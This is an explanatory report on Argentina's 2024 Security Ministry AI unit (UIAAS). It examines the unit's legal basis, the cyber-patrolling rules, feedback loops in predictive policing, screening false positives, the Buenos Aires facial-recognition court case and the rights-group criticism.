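# Argentina's AI Unit for Security (UIAAS) and the Dispute over Predictive Policing

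## What did Resolution 710/2024 create, and what may the unit do?

The Unidad de Inteligencia Artificial Aplicada a la Seguridad (UIAAS), or Unit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Security, is a body in Argentina's Security Ministry whose task is to use artificial intelligence against crime. Patricia Bullrich, security minister under President Javier Milei, created it through the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024). She signed the six-article resolution on 26 July 2024, and the official gazette published it on 29 July.

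A ministerial resolution is an executive act that a minister issues under powers granted by statute, in this case the Law of Ministries. Congress does not vote on it. It ranks below the Constitution and the laws, so it cannot give the police a power that either denies them. Any later minister can repeal it without Congress, as ministers had already done twice with earlier rules on police monitoring of the internet.

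### Structure and stated reasons

The unit belongs to the ministry's Directorate of Cybercrime and Cyber Affairs, which answers to the minister's cabinet of advisers. The Directorate's director heads the unit. At the time of the launch, this was Federico Pierri, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina goes Minority Report with new AI security unit*. The other members come from the federal police and security forces under the ministry: the Federal Police, the Airport Security Police, the Gendarmerie, the Naval Prefecture and the Federal Prison Service. The chief of each force chooses its representatives.

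The Directorate is a slightly odd place for a unit with police work to do. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) points out that a government decision of May 2024 gave the Directorate responsibility for planning, technical assistance and coordination, but no direct part in operations or investigations. In a 2025 resolution, the Ministerio de Seguridad likewise described one of the Directorate's main tasks as developing policies, procedures and systems against cybercrime. Yet Article 3 of Resolution 710/2024 gives the unit the mission of using AI to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime. Perhaps the officers on loan do the police work and the Directorate coordinates them, but Bullrich did not set out this division of labour.

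According to the preamble, the measure requires no budget spending. That is plausible for creating the unit, since the forces already pay the people they send. But it can hardly be true of all the unit's listed functions, which include drones and live video analysis. The ministry later bought drones and software through separate procurements.

In a few lines of the same preamble, Bullrich justifies the unit by calling AI one of the most important socio-technological changes for the population. She names the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Israel, France, Singapore and India, "among others", as pioneers in using it in government and in their security forces. She argues that AI can help the forces respond faster and more precisely, and that applying it to crime is therefore "indispensable". Her argument rests almost entirely on these countries' example, since she cites no evaluation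 of their results and no figures on crime in Argentina. The criminal-law scholar Marcelo Riquert (2024), in *Libertad vs. seguridad*, objected that some of the places held up as models had recently banned or tightly restricted the same tools.

The preamble also lists what the pioneers use AI for: video analysis and facial recognition, crime prediction, cybersecurity, data analysis, drones and robotics, communication and coordination, virtual assistants, social-media analysis, and the detection of fraud and anomalies. The list of the unit's functions repeats these in the same order, but adds online patrolling at the start and omits virtual assistants. The drafters seem to have started from what police forces abroad do with AI rather than from what the Argentine forces had or needed.

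### The eleven functions

Article 4 lists eleven functions, lettered a to k, that the unit is assigned and permitted to carry out. The list is not evidence that the unit has the software for any of them, or that any officer has ever performed one.

Two of the functions concern online monitoring. Under (a) the unit may patrol open social networks, applications and websites, as well as the "deep" or "dark" web, the part of the internet that ordinary search engines do not reach. This is commonly called cyber-patrolling, in which police search openly accessible sites and social media for signs of crime without a court order. The unit may do this to investigate crimes, identify those responsible and detect "situations of serious risk to security", within the Constitution and the law. Under (j) it may analyse activity on social networks to detect potential threats, identify the movements of criminal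 groups or "prever disturbios" (foresee disturbances). The resolution defines neither a serious risk nor a disturbance. The second omission is more troublesome, because people organise lawful and unlawful demonstrations on the same platforms, so anyone monitoring them for signs of a riot will also read about lawful protests.

Monitoring of this kind overlaps with open-source intelligence, in which analysts compile openly accessible information, often with software that links people, accounts and events. While an officer on cyber-patrol looks for an offence, an analyst doing open-source intelligence can build a profile of a person from separate pieces of public information. Riquert cites the Argentine authors Juan Argibay Molina and Marcos Candiotto, who argue that this can intrude on privacy more than a conventional inquiry does, because what people post stays online and a search can cover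 years of it.

Functions (b) and (c) cover images and faces. Function (b) is to identify and compare images, on paper or in digital form. This is broad enough to include retrospective facial recognition, in which police match a stored picture during an investigation. Function (c) is to analyse security-camera footage in real time to detect "suspicious activities" or identify wanted people, which means live facial recognition. The gazette text reads "reconocimiento fácil" ("easy recognition"), evidently a misprint for "facial". The resolution does not specify which collections of photographs the unit may compare faces against.

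Function (d), which has drawn the most press attention, is to use machine-learning algorithms (programs that find patterns in data) on historical crime records to "predecir futuros delitos y ayudar a prevenirlos" (predict future crimes and help prevent them). This is predictive policing, the use of past data to estimate where crime will occur (place-based) or who will be involved in it (person-based). The wording of (d) would allow either. Function (f) is closer to the person-based kind, since it lets the unit process large volumes of data from various sources to "create profiles of suspects" or find links between cases. The article does not limit those sources to police files or require that a person already be under investigation before the unit profiles them.

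Under (g), the unit may patrol large areas by drone, provide aerial surveillance and respond to emergencies. Under (h), it may use robots for dangerous work such as defusing explosives. For cybersecurity, (e) lets it spot unusual patterns in computer networks and detect malware, phishing and other attacks before they happen. Function (k) is to detect suspicious financial transactions "or anomalous behaviour" that could indicate illegal activity. On its face, "anomalous behaviour" is not limited to financial matters. Function (i) is to improve communication among the federal forces so that critical information moves between them quickly.

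### The cyber-patrolling protocol

The resolution has almost no operating rules of its own, so most of the limits on the unit depend on an earlier protocol. Article 5 requires the unit to adapt its mission and functions to that protocol, the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 428/2024*, which Bullrich signed on 27 May 2024 and the gazette published the next day.

The protocol lets the federal forces do preventive work online, using only public websites and open digital sources. Its listed subjects include drugs, weapons, threats, counterfeit goods, cruelty to animals, child sexual abuse images, money laundering and terrorism, as well as searches for missing people and for people wanted by the courts. But item (o) adds any other offence that police can learn of through cyberspace, so the list sets no real boundary. Marval O'Farrell Mairal's *Fight Against Cybercrime Now Strengthened* (2025)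 records that the ministry added unauthorised financial intermediation with cryptoassets in December 2024, although item (o) seems already to have covered it.

The limits are more substantial. Police may not gather information, produce intelligence or store data on people solely because of their race, religion, private actions or political opinion. They need court authorisation to process sensitive personal data or children's posts, or to use an undercover agent. They must disregard normal online conduct that shows no intent to break a rule, and cyber-patrolling may not interfere with freedom of expression. They may not stockpile what they find, and must destroy it if no court case follows. Article 5 of the protocol allows the forces to use AI tools only as far as the work strictly requires, and under the ministry's supervision. The ministry also sets the priorities, partly based on calls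 to Line 134, an anonymous tip line. Riquert notes that the government had promoted the line during strikes and protests as a way to report threats.

The idea that police may do all this without a judge predates Bullrich's protocol, and governments of different parties have shared it. It first appeared in an instruction that the ministry's Security Secretariat issued on 26 July 2018, under President Mauricio Macri, when Bullrich was also minister. The secretariat told the forces' cybercrime units to look into a list of offences on publicly accessible sites and forbade them to stockpile information. The ministry never published the instruction in the gazette, according to press reports that Riquert cites.

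Sabina Frederic, security minister under Macri's opponent and successor Alberto Fernández, repealed that instruction and replaced it with a new protocol in the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 144/2020* (2020). Sources in her ministry told El Cronista that the old rules were arbitrary and unspecific, and had led to court cases, mostly against young people who had posted violent or hateful remarks about the government. Frederic's resolution also contains the fullest official argument for patrolling without a warrant, which is that preventing crime is part of the ordinary duty of the police, online as on the street, and needs no judge's approval. Once officers find signs of an offence, they must report it to a prosecutor or court, and criminal investigation then proceeds at the judiciary's request. Intelligence work is a third activity, which a separate law assigns to other bodies. Function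 (a) of the UIAAS fits this scheme badly because it combines investigating crimes and detecting risks in a single sentence.

The rules are in an annex, the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Protocolo General para la Prevención Policial del Delito* (2020), and differ from the 2024 protocol in several ways relevant to the unit.

| Subject | 2020 protocol | 2024 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Closed list, for the duration of the Covid-19 emergency | Any offence police can learn of online |
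| Protest and dissent | Police may not use open sources to gather information on either | No such ban; a general duty not to interfere with free expression |
| Membership of parties, unions and associations | Not a permissible reason to collect data | Not mentioned |
| Sensitive data, such as political opinions or health | "Particular attention" | No processing without a court's authorisation |
| Criminal-intelligence staff | May not take part | No rule |
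| AI tools | No rule | Strict need, under the ministry's supervision |
| Outside scrutiny | Consultative board, with seats offered to Congress, the courts and ombudsmen | No equivalent |

The later text has a firmer rule on sensitive data. Argentine law counts union membership as sensitive, so union members keep some of their earlier protection. But nothing in the later text replaces the earlier ban on monitoring protest. That is probably the most important difference between the two texts, because the unit is tasked with predicting disturbances.

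The Fernández government itself repealed Frederic's protocol through Resolution 720/2022, published in the gazette on 31 October 2022. According to Amnesty International, the stated reason was that the protocol had responded to the particular circumstances of the pandemic. Bullrich's ministry later wrote in the preamble of the 2024 protocol that the 2020 one had suffered from "serious defects" of interpretation. The federal forces had no protocol for cyber-patrolling from the repeal until May 2024.

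Bullrich's position had also changed. Riquert recalls that in April 2020, when she was out of office, she denounced Frederic's remark about gauging the "social mood" from social media as illegal espionage, though a week later she said she supported cyber-patrolling as such. In his view, foreseeing disturbances amounts to gauging the social mood.

### What the resolution leaves open

Much of the unit's work falls outside the protocol meant to govern it. The protocol was written for police reading public web pages. Street cameras, drones and archives of crime records are not open digital sources, so Article 5 can be read in two ways. If the protocol's restriction to open sources applies to everything the unit does, live facial recognition and prediction from police records are forbidden, which would make functions (c) and (d) pointless. If the protocol applies only to online work, those functions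 have no specific rules. The second reading seems more likely.

Police must destroy the data they collect on cyber-patrol unless a court case follows. That rule is hard to reconcile with training a system on historical records or building profiles from many sources, because both involve keeping data. The resolution sets no retention period for camera footage, face templates, profiles or predictions.

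Bullrich's resolution sets no maximum error rate for face matching, does not require predictive models to pass a test before use, and does not require a person to check a match before officers act on it. Someone the software wrongly flags has no right under the resolution to learn of the error or have the record corrected, and would have to rely on general law, such as the data-protection statute.

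The protocol requires the forces to keep their online work traceable and auditable, and to let the ministry publish regular figures on cases and people. They must also send a monthly report on the complaints they have filed to the Directorate, whose director runs the unit. Amnesty International found no mention in the resolution of external oversight or human-rights impact assessments, and Riquert's first objection to the scheme concerned who would control the controller. The resolution also does not specify who would supply the technology. When the Buenos Aires Herald asked, the ministry's spokespeople did not confirm what software the unit would use and gave no specifics on where its data would come from.

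## How would its prediction and monitoring tools work, and how do they fail?

The Security Ministry has not disclosed any predictive system that the UIAAS uses. Amnesty International reviewed the ministry's 2024 and 2025 procurement and found no detailed information on purchases of predictive software. The best guide to how such a system would work is research from other countries on the type of tool the resolution names, though anything built for the unit could differ.

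### From records to patrols

Place-based prediction starts from a log of past incidents, each with a type, place and time. The software divides the city into small cells, estimates how many incidents to expect in each, and ranks the cells by that estimate. Commanders then send patrols to the highest-ranked cells. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on whether machine-learning systems stay fair over time, simulates a version in which the estimates cover the next day and extra police go to the top 50 cells.

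The best-known product of this kind is PredPol, from the United States. Its designers borrowed a model from earthquake science, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the expected rate of incidents in a cell at time t as:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the cell's background rate, and the sum runs over its earlier incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident adds a boost that fades at rate ω, and θ is the average number of further incidents each one triggers. If ω were 0.1 per day, the boost would halve in about a week. The idea is plausible for burglary, since a burglar who succeeds in one street may well return to it.

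The formula's only input is recorded incidents. It doesn't use residents' race or income, but it predicts where police will record an incident, which may not be where most crime happens. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats Haskins's explanation that relying on records is a bigger problem for crime than for earthquakes, because seismographs register quakes wherever they strike, whereas police patrol some streets far more than others.

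Person-based prediction software ranks people by how likely they are to commit a crime or fall victim to one. It calculates each person's score from police records such as arrests, stops and intelligence reports. People with high scores will probably encounter the police more often, and each encounter creates a record that can raise their score.

Amnesty International's 2025 study *Automated Racism* found that at least 33 police forces in the United Kingdom had used systems for prediction, profiling or risk assessment. The systems drew on police and criminal-justice data, which over-represent racialised groups and the areas that police already watched most closely. The figure of 33 is evidence of how common these tools have become, but it does not measure how often their predictions were wrong.

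### The feedback loop

A feedback loop arises when predictions direct the patrols and what the patrols record feeds the next predictions. Suppose that two districts, North and South, have exactly the same amount of crime. Police have recorded 60 offences in North and 40 in South, perhaps because they used to patrol North more. The force has ten patrols, and each records one offence a month wherever it goes. North's share of all records ought to be 50%, but this is how it would develop:

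| Time | All patrols to the top district | Patrols split by records | All to the top, plus victims' reports | Split by records, plus victims' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 month | 64% | 60% | 62% | 58% |
| 2 months | 67% | 60% | 63% | 57% |
| 12 months | 82% | 60% | 65% | 54% |

In the first case North has 70 of 110 records after one month and 80 of 120 after two. No patrol visits South, so nothing corrects the ranking. In the second case six patrols add six records in North and four patrols add four in South, so North's share stays at 60% every month. This failure is milder but perhaps harder to notice, because each month's figures seem to confirm the forecast.

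The last two columns assume that victims in each district also report ten offences a month. These reports weaken the loop because they come in whether or not a patrol is nearby. If commanders split the patrols by records, the original error slowly disappears. If they send every patrol to the top district, North's share still climbs, but it levels off at two-thirds instead of approaching 100%.

Ensign and colleagues proved a version of this that allows for chance. They modelled the records as red and black balls in an urn, one colour for each district. The colour drawn decides which district the officer visits, and finding a crime there adds another ball of that colour. If crime is equal in both districts, each district's long-run share of visits is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting balls. From a start of 60 and 40, the first district's share would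 most likely settle between 50% and 70%, and more patrolling would not bring it closer to the true 50%. The result is worse if the districts differ even slightly. When a visit has a 10% chance of turning up a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes almost always to the second.

In their model, residents' reports reduce this distortion but don't remove it. If a district has 60% of the crime, and reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, their formula assigns it about 65% of the patrols. They also showed that changing the data before it enters the software can stop the runaway loop without changing the software itself. So the fault can be fixed in principle, at least where police record patrol discoveries and residents' reports separately.

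Victims' reports have their own bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test of this by Akpinar and colleagues, who generated artificial crime data for Bogotá and removed some of the crimes to match how often victims in each district go to the police. Two prediction models then placed too few hot spots in the districts where victims seldom report. A system that relies on victims' reports could therefore give less protection to people who distrust the police.

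### What trials and simulations have found

The argument over bias became serious in 2016 with a simulation by Lum and Isaac. They ran PredPol's method on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the predictions with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public-health data. The predictions diverged from the estimated pattern of drug use and would have sent police repeatedly to the same low-income and minority neighbourhoods. In 2022 Chapman and colleagues ran a simulation in which crime was distributed at random. When police went only to the ten top-ranked regions, clear hot spots had appeared after 48 simulated days, but none formed without feedback. Semsar and colleagues object that some concentration is inevitable when only ten regions get any police, so it is unclear how much of it the model itself caused.

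The best evidence on the other side is a randomised trial of real patrols in Los Angeles, which Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues published in 2018. Human analysts chose 20 hot spots on some days, and the earthquake-style algorithm chose them on others. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. A field trial should count for more than a simulation on that question.

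But the question was fairly narrow. The researchers compared the model with analysts, whose own choices may have been biased, so a tie does not show that either method is fair. They also did not look at where police ended up after a long period of feedback, which is the problem found in the simulations. Mohler had also helped to develop the model.

Semsar and colleagues have since compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, in which police map where recent crimes cluster. They tested two kinds of hot-spot map, one using the last month of crime records and the other using a year or more. They used more than 200,000 crime records from Baltimore and simulated 300 days of patrols, 20 times in each of eight settings. The settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all types or aggravated assault only) and whether residents' reports counted. Each officer in a neighbourhood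 had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there.

On average over the 300 days, PredPol led to the most detected crime in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. However, its distribution of police across neighbourhoods became less equal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-term map. By the last day, the long-term map was detecting the most crime in six settings. PredPol started well but deteriorated faster, and 300 days is short compared with how long a police force would use such a system.

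The direction of the bias also depended on the data. PredPol's focus moved towards Black neighbourhoods when the researchers gave it data on aggravated assaults alone, and towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when they gave it data on all crimes. A system in Argentina may therefore not reproduce the pattern found in Oakland or Baltimore. Semsar and colleagues recommend simulating a system on local data before any police force uses it.

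The simulation has serious limits. It treats the police database as a complete list of crimes, although many crimes are never reported to the police. It assumes that residents report 40% of offences in every neighbourhood, which excludes the uneven reporting found in the Bogotá data. It also assumes that patrols have no effect on the amount of crime. Since deterrence is the main reason for sending patrols, neither this study nor the comparison of arrests in Los Angeles can settle whether prediction makes a city safer.

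### Precedents in Argentina and Chile

Argentina has already tried the simpler method, hot-spot policing. In 2017 the Security Ministry began a programme, supported by the Inter-American Development Bank, that used historical crime data to decide where to send police but did not explicitly use AI. According to Amnesty International, the funding still seems to be in place, within a federal security programme for which the bank is lending 25 million dollars. Amnesty warns that such programmes can deepen existing bias and make a constant police presence seem normal in stigmatised neighbourhoods. Its warning is about the method in general and includes no measurements from Argentina. The Baltimore results suggest taking it seriously even when a programme does not use AI, because hot-spot maps produced feedback loops there too.

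Chile went further with its Urban Crime Prediction System. According to Amnesty International's summary of a study by the NGO Derechos Digitales, the system drew mainly on police cases involving crimes of major social significance and on AUPOL, a database run by the Carabineros, the national police. AUPOL holds the names, identity numbers, addresses, gender and occupations of victims, witnesses and people who report crimes.

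The study concluded that the system tended to reinforce surveillance and prolong preventive identity checks in areas that already had a bad reputation, and that it had no clear mechanism for independent audit. The UIAAS's power to build profiles from many sources is broad enough to allow something similar.

### Screening social media

Real threats on social networks are rare, so even an accurate tool for finding them can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 accounts pose a real threat, and a tool catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It would produce 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. At ten minutes per flagged account, one officer working 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks to check them all.

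Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, where the base rate is how common threats are. Making the tool better at catching threats would hardly help, because it already misses only one. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1% would help a great deal, but the tool would still flag about ten innocent people for every real threat.

It also means that an accuracy figure is a poor guide to how useful a tool's alarms are. Semsar and colleagues cite a model by Tam and colleagues that combined tweets with crime records and judged with about 97% accuracy whether a tweet pointed to a crime. If a tool made 3% of errors in each group of the example above, it would raise 97 true alarms and 29,997 false ones. A tool that never flagged anybody would be 99.99% accurate, even though it would miss every real case.

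Other researchers have used tweets only in bulk, and found that the number of crime-related tweets roughly followed the number of recorded crimes for some offences. This is easier than screening individuals, because a steady error rate does little to distort a trend, while each screening error misjudges a person.

Such a tool could still be useful if officers treat an alarm only as a reason to look, because it would narrow a million accounts to about 10,000 and miss only one real threat. The danger is in how police treat the 9,999 people flagged wrongly, and particularly in whether they keep those people's names. Any tool would probably be less accurate at predicting disturbances, because threats have some typical wording, while a call to join a march may read the same whether or not the march ends peacefully.

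### Facial recognition in Buenos Aires

The city of Buenos Aires, not the national ministry, has already run a full trial of live facial recognition in Argentina. In 2019 the city introduced its Fugitive Facial Recognition System (SRFP, by its Spanish initials). According to El Cronista's *El polémico plan del Gobierno que usa cámaras para reconocer delincuentes*, Diego Santilli, the city's deputy head of government, argued that no one could remember thousands of faces and promised that the city would look only for people wanted by the courts.

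*Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) sets out the steps. The system took the identity-card numbers from CONARC, the national list of fugitives, and used them to fetch biometric data from RENAPER, the national registry of persons. It loaded these data into a search engine and then into the city's cameras, which raised an alert when a passing face matched. The whole process was automatic and unmonitored. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Argentina*, the cameras covered places such as the three main railway stations and the underground, which carries more than 1.3 million passengers a day. If the software mismatched only one face in 1,000, and each passenger passed one camera, it would raise about 1,300 false alerts a day, another example of the base-rate problem.

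Many of the known errors came from the list of fugitives rather than from face matching. An update in 2020 cut the list from 46,000 records to 33,000, according to the court ruling that Amnesty International cites, and the official in charge of it acknowledged that using it for face recognition could lead to false positives. Police detained innocent people as a result, and some went to prison. Better face matching would not have prevented this, because if a fugitive's record has somebody else's identity number, the software fetches the wrong person's photograph and then correctly recognises that person. La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento* reported that one woman whom police detained should not have been on the list.

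Worse, evidence in the lawsuit revealed that the city police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people, according to *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed* (2023) by CELS, a human-rights organisation that took part in the case. That is more than 150 people for every fugitive on the list. The Argentine Observatory of Information Rights (ODIA), a digital-rights group, had brought the case in 2020 as an amparo, a fast procedure for protecting basic rights. In *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), it challenged both the city ministry's resolution on the system and the city law behind it.

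Those people included politicians, union and human-rights leaders, judges, business people and journalists, according to El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA*. A technical examination also found 15,459 people in the search engine who were not on the fugitive list. The city's agreement with the registry required it to destroy the data once it no longer needed them, with a registry official present, according to a resolution of the Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), the federal prosecution service. Nobody was checking whether the city followed these rules.

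In April 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the city's facial recognition system. The city had told the court that the system was not running, but the court held that restarting it could seriously harm people's rights (Buenos Aires court of first instance, 2022). In July the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and upheld the city's appeal against his order (La Nación, *Reconocimiento facial*, 2022). His replacement, Judge Liberatori, ruled in September that the way the city had implemented the system was unconstitutional. The Court of Appeals confirmed this on 28 April 2023 and kept the system suspended until the city put the required safeguards in place.

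The system may now be returning. Amnesty International still described it as suspended in its 2026 study, but in October 2026 Abel reported that the suspension had ended, on condition that auditors can examine it. The parties have not yet agreed on the kind of audit. The simplest would compare the system's inputs and outputs to look for bias. A second kind would examine the data and their effect on privacy, and the most thorough would test every module separately.

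A year earlier the contractor had said it could not hand over any information, because it held only a commercial licence for another company's software. The city now wants a different supplier, and would add a face to the system only when a judge requests it, instead of copying the whole list. The ruling also bars the supplier from training its own AI on footage from the city's cameras.

Brodersen (2025) reported in *Reconocimiento facial* in December that several provinces were going ahead with facial recognition systems like the one the courts had stopped in the capital.

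## What do critics object to, and how has the government answered?

### The government's case

Santiago González Bellengeri gave the most detailed public defence of the unit just after its launch. La Nación's *Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich* identified him as head of the Directorate, although the Buenos Aires Herald had named Federico Pierri in that post. González Bellengeri argued that the unit would use a new tool to improve existing police work. He compared cyber-patrolling to an officer walking down a street, who looks for the crime and not the person. If someone offers drugs for sale in an online group, he said, the police take the matter to court, which then requests information about it, and they do not look for personal data without a court order. He added that an analyst considers the context of an angry post, and that people outside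 the unit decide whether a case goes ahead. His examples of the unit's targets were human trafficking and drug trafficking.

In its announcement, the ministry promised faster and more precise responses to threats and emergencies, and repeated that other countries already use AI this way (reported in El Cronista, 2024). The limits in the cyber-patrolling protocol, especially its restriction to open sources, also support the government's case.

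Some legal specialists accept the core of this. Riquert cites Daniela Dupuy and Catalina Neme, who hold that cyber-patrolling is not criminal intelligence and that the question in each case is whether police went beyond public material into private material. He agrees, and has no objection in principle to bomb-disposal robots or better communication between forces. He also notes that Spain's Supreme Court has accepted police searches of open networks for child sexual exploitation and cyberterrorism.

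González Bellengeri described a much smaller unit than the one Bullrich created. Looking for drug offers in open groups fits function (a), but function (f) covers building profiles of suspects, which means looking for particular people. Predicting crimes with machine learning is also hardly an existing police procedure. His assurances, even if sincere, do not limit what Article 4 permits.

### Whether a minister can authorise this

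As Amnesty International explains, treaties with constitutional rank in Argentina allow the state to interfere with privacy, expression and assembly only if a law provides for the measure, its aim is legitimate, and it is necessary and proportionate. The law must also state precisely who may order surveillance, under what conditions and for how long. Bullrich's resolution is not an act of Congress, and it is not precise on these points.

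Oscar Agost Carreño, a deputy from Hacemos Coalición Federal, an opposition bloc open to dialogue with the government, objected on this ground. According to El Cronista, he wanted Congress to urgently debate AI in security, using bills his side had already presented. He did not oppose the technology itself. The constitutional lawyer Félix Lonigro was more cautious and told the newspaper that the effect on privacy would depend on how each country regulates AI.

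Riquert identifies two functions that fit poorly with existing statutes. The codes of criminal procedure do not provide for gathering evidence with drones, so courts might throw out what the drones record. Function (k), on suspicious transactions, would let the Security Ministry work outside the system set up by a 2000 law, which created a Financial Information Unit and specifies who must report to it.

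Five left-wing deputies, including Biasi and Schlotthauer, went further and presented a bill whose only operative article annuls the resolution. They argue that the resolution legalises mass spying on people who have committed no crime, and that police may not go on "fishing expeditions" without first defining what they are looking for and whom they are watching. They also quote a lawyer's fear that the unit could read emails and private messages, although the protocol restricts it to public sources.

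Another deputy, Macha (2024), proposed that the lower house ask the executive for a report on the unit's structure, tools, suppliers, budget and audits. This was the most modest of the initiatives because it would not have changed any rules.

None of them has stopped the unit. Congress had not annulled the resolution by February 2026, when the ministry was still answering questions about it. Under Argentine law a bill lapses unless at least one chamber passes it in the parliamentary year it was introduced or the next, so a 2024 bill that neither chamber passed would have expired by early 2026. Amnesty International's 2026 study relies on Amnesty's own requests for official information about the unit and mentions no report to the deputies. A lower house committee began discussing several AI bills a week after Bullrich's announcement, according to the Buenos Aires Herald. But Demian Reidel,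 Milei's chief adviser, promised that "no stupid regulation is going to pass", and in 2026 Amnesty was still asking for a binding law on AI.

The government has also partly repaired the legal basis. In June 2025 it amended the Federal Police statute by decree, under special powers that Congress had granted the executive in 2024. The new statute lets the Federal Police patrol open networks to prevent crime without a judge's authorisation. This is a stronger legal basis than a ministerial resolution, but it covers only online patrolling by one of the unit's five forces. The objection still applies to live facial recognition and crime prediction.

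### Privacy and profiling

Beatriz Busaniche, who directs the digital-rights foundation Vía Libre, called cyber-patrolling "illegal surveillance" in the Buenos Aires Herald, because Argentine law forbids intelligence work on citizens without a warrant. She made the same objection to Frederic's protocol in 2020, under a different government, saying that a resolution could not override the law.

Javier Pallero, an internet-policy analyst, told La Nación that intelligence, meaning surveillance of specific people and conduct, requires a judge's control and suspicion of a specific crime. He argued that collecting information in general and checking it afterwards for offences is therefore unlawful. He also rejected the comparison with a street patrol, saying that reading what people write is closer to posting an officer at every bar table, and that whoever reads the words can hardly avoid linking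 them to the person who wrote them.

Yet Pallero and González Bellengeri are closer than they appear. Pallero would accept preventive monitoring if it stayed with very general terms and was backed by a proper law and constant judicial control. In Pallero's view, it would become criminal intelligence once officers looked further into particular people's posts. González Bellengeri also said that officers would not go into people's profiles. He offered roughly the monitoring Pallero would accept, but without the law or judicial control.

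Whether the unit's work counts as intelligence matters because the intelligence law, Law 25.520, prohibits more than the ministry's protocol does. Both ban gathering information on people merely for reasons such as race or political opinion, but the law as it stood in 2024 also banned gathering it merely because people belonged to parties, unions or community organisations, or because of any lawful activity. In August 2024 seven organisations pointed out, in CELS's *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública* (2024), that the protocol included only some of these prohibitions, and asked how the unit would comply with the rest.

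The government has been inconsistent about whether this work is intelligence. González Bellengeri said that the unit would not do intelligence on people, but in 2025 the ministry refused to answer Amnesty International's questions about cyber-patrolling on the grounds that the intelligence system's activities are confidential. The statutory prohibitions apply if the work is intelligence, and if it is not, the ministry has no good reason to invoke intelligence secrecy.

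The data-protection law, Law 25.326, is less of an obstacle to ordinary police work because it allows police to process personal data for public security without consent, as far as their legal tasks strictly require. But it also requires a specific purpose and prohibits excessive processing. Profiling from "various sources" under function (f) is hard to reconcile with either rule. Macha asked the executive to explain how the unit would comply with five articles of the law, including those on consent, sensitive data and security.

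Riquert reads (f) as permission to sort the whole population into suspects and non-suspects by criteria that nobody could inspect, which is the worst use the wording allows. But (f) would also cover a program that linked burglaries by the tools used, and few people would object to that. The government answers, correctly, that existing law applies, but people cannot use that law to challenge a profile they never learn about.

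### Speech and protest

The Center for Studies on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information (CELE), at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, warned that the state had used such technologies before to profile academics, journalists, politicians and activists. Biometric Update's *Argentina’s plan to fight crime with AI draws concerns from rights groups* gives an example. In 2020 it emerged that the Federal Intelligence Agency had collected details on more than 400 journalists, as well as academics, business people and social organisations, around World Trade Organization events in 2017 and 2018.

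CELE also objected to an intention to identify protesters by their faces. Bullrich's resolution does not mention this, but her ministry's earlier rules give some reason to suspect it. In December 2023 the ministry issued a protocol against roadblocks that allows the federal forces to use video to identify the "perpetrators, accomplices and instigators" of a blockade. The protocol also provides for a register of the organisations involved, and for sending the details of foreigners with temporary residence to the immigration authority.

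The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that police may use surveillance technology to detect threats of violence at assemblies, but warns that this can invade privacy and discourage people from attending. Riquert objects that "disturbances" covers much more than violence. A protest can disturb the peace without anyone committing a crime.

Critics also fear a chilling effect, in which people limit lawful speech or protest because they believe they are being watched. Amnesty International tried to document this by interviewing 21 people between October and December 2025, 13 individually and eight in groups. They included journalists, activists, pensioners and students. All believed the state had watched them or at least knew who they were.

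Some people had changed their behaviour. Two migrants had stopped going to protests for fear of losing their immigration status. During an investigation, a media worker found evidence of surveillance through biometric data, but decided not to sue because family members might face reprisals. Paula Cejas of the International Federation of Journalists said some organisations had moved from WhatsApp to Signal or Telegram. Ana Tapia, who belongs to a pensioners' group that marches every Wednesday, said its members had changed their strategies but had not stopped marching.

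Surveillance is hard to separate from the other things these people feared. Matías Darabós, who records police abuses at marches, stopped attending some of them after police kicked him. The same media worker said that surveillance felt abstract compared with the risk of tear gas or a beating. Several young people had closed their accounts or posted less, mainly because of online harassment, which they did not blame only on the state.

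The interviews are decent evidence that fear of being watched changes how some people protest and speak, but they cannot show how common this is in Argentina. All 21 interviewees lived in Buenos Aires, the study focused on people with experience of protests near Congress, and four came from Amnesty's youth group. This sample could exaggerate the effect, because people who protest against the government have more reason to fear it. It could also understate the effect, because people who gave up protesting years ago would have been harder to find. Amnesty also had no earlier interviews to compare these with.

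The interviews also do not measure the effect of the UIAAS. Participants talked about drones, street cameras, police filming and profiling under an earlier government. Cejas came closest to discussing the unit when she mentioned cyber-patrolling among the things that keep journalists on alert.

González Bellengeri replied to such fears that nobody needed to stop writing, because the unit would not persecute anyone. When La Nación pointed out that people had been detained over tweets, such as a football chant, he answered that an analyst would distinguish anger from a real threat and that the ministry was emphasising training. Trained analysts are a sensible safeguard against wrongful reports to the courts, but they do much less to prevent self-censorship, which depends on what people believe the police might do. A published definition of a disturbance would probably reassure people more than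 a promise of good intentions.

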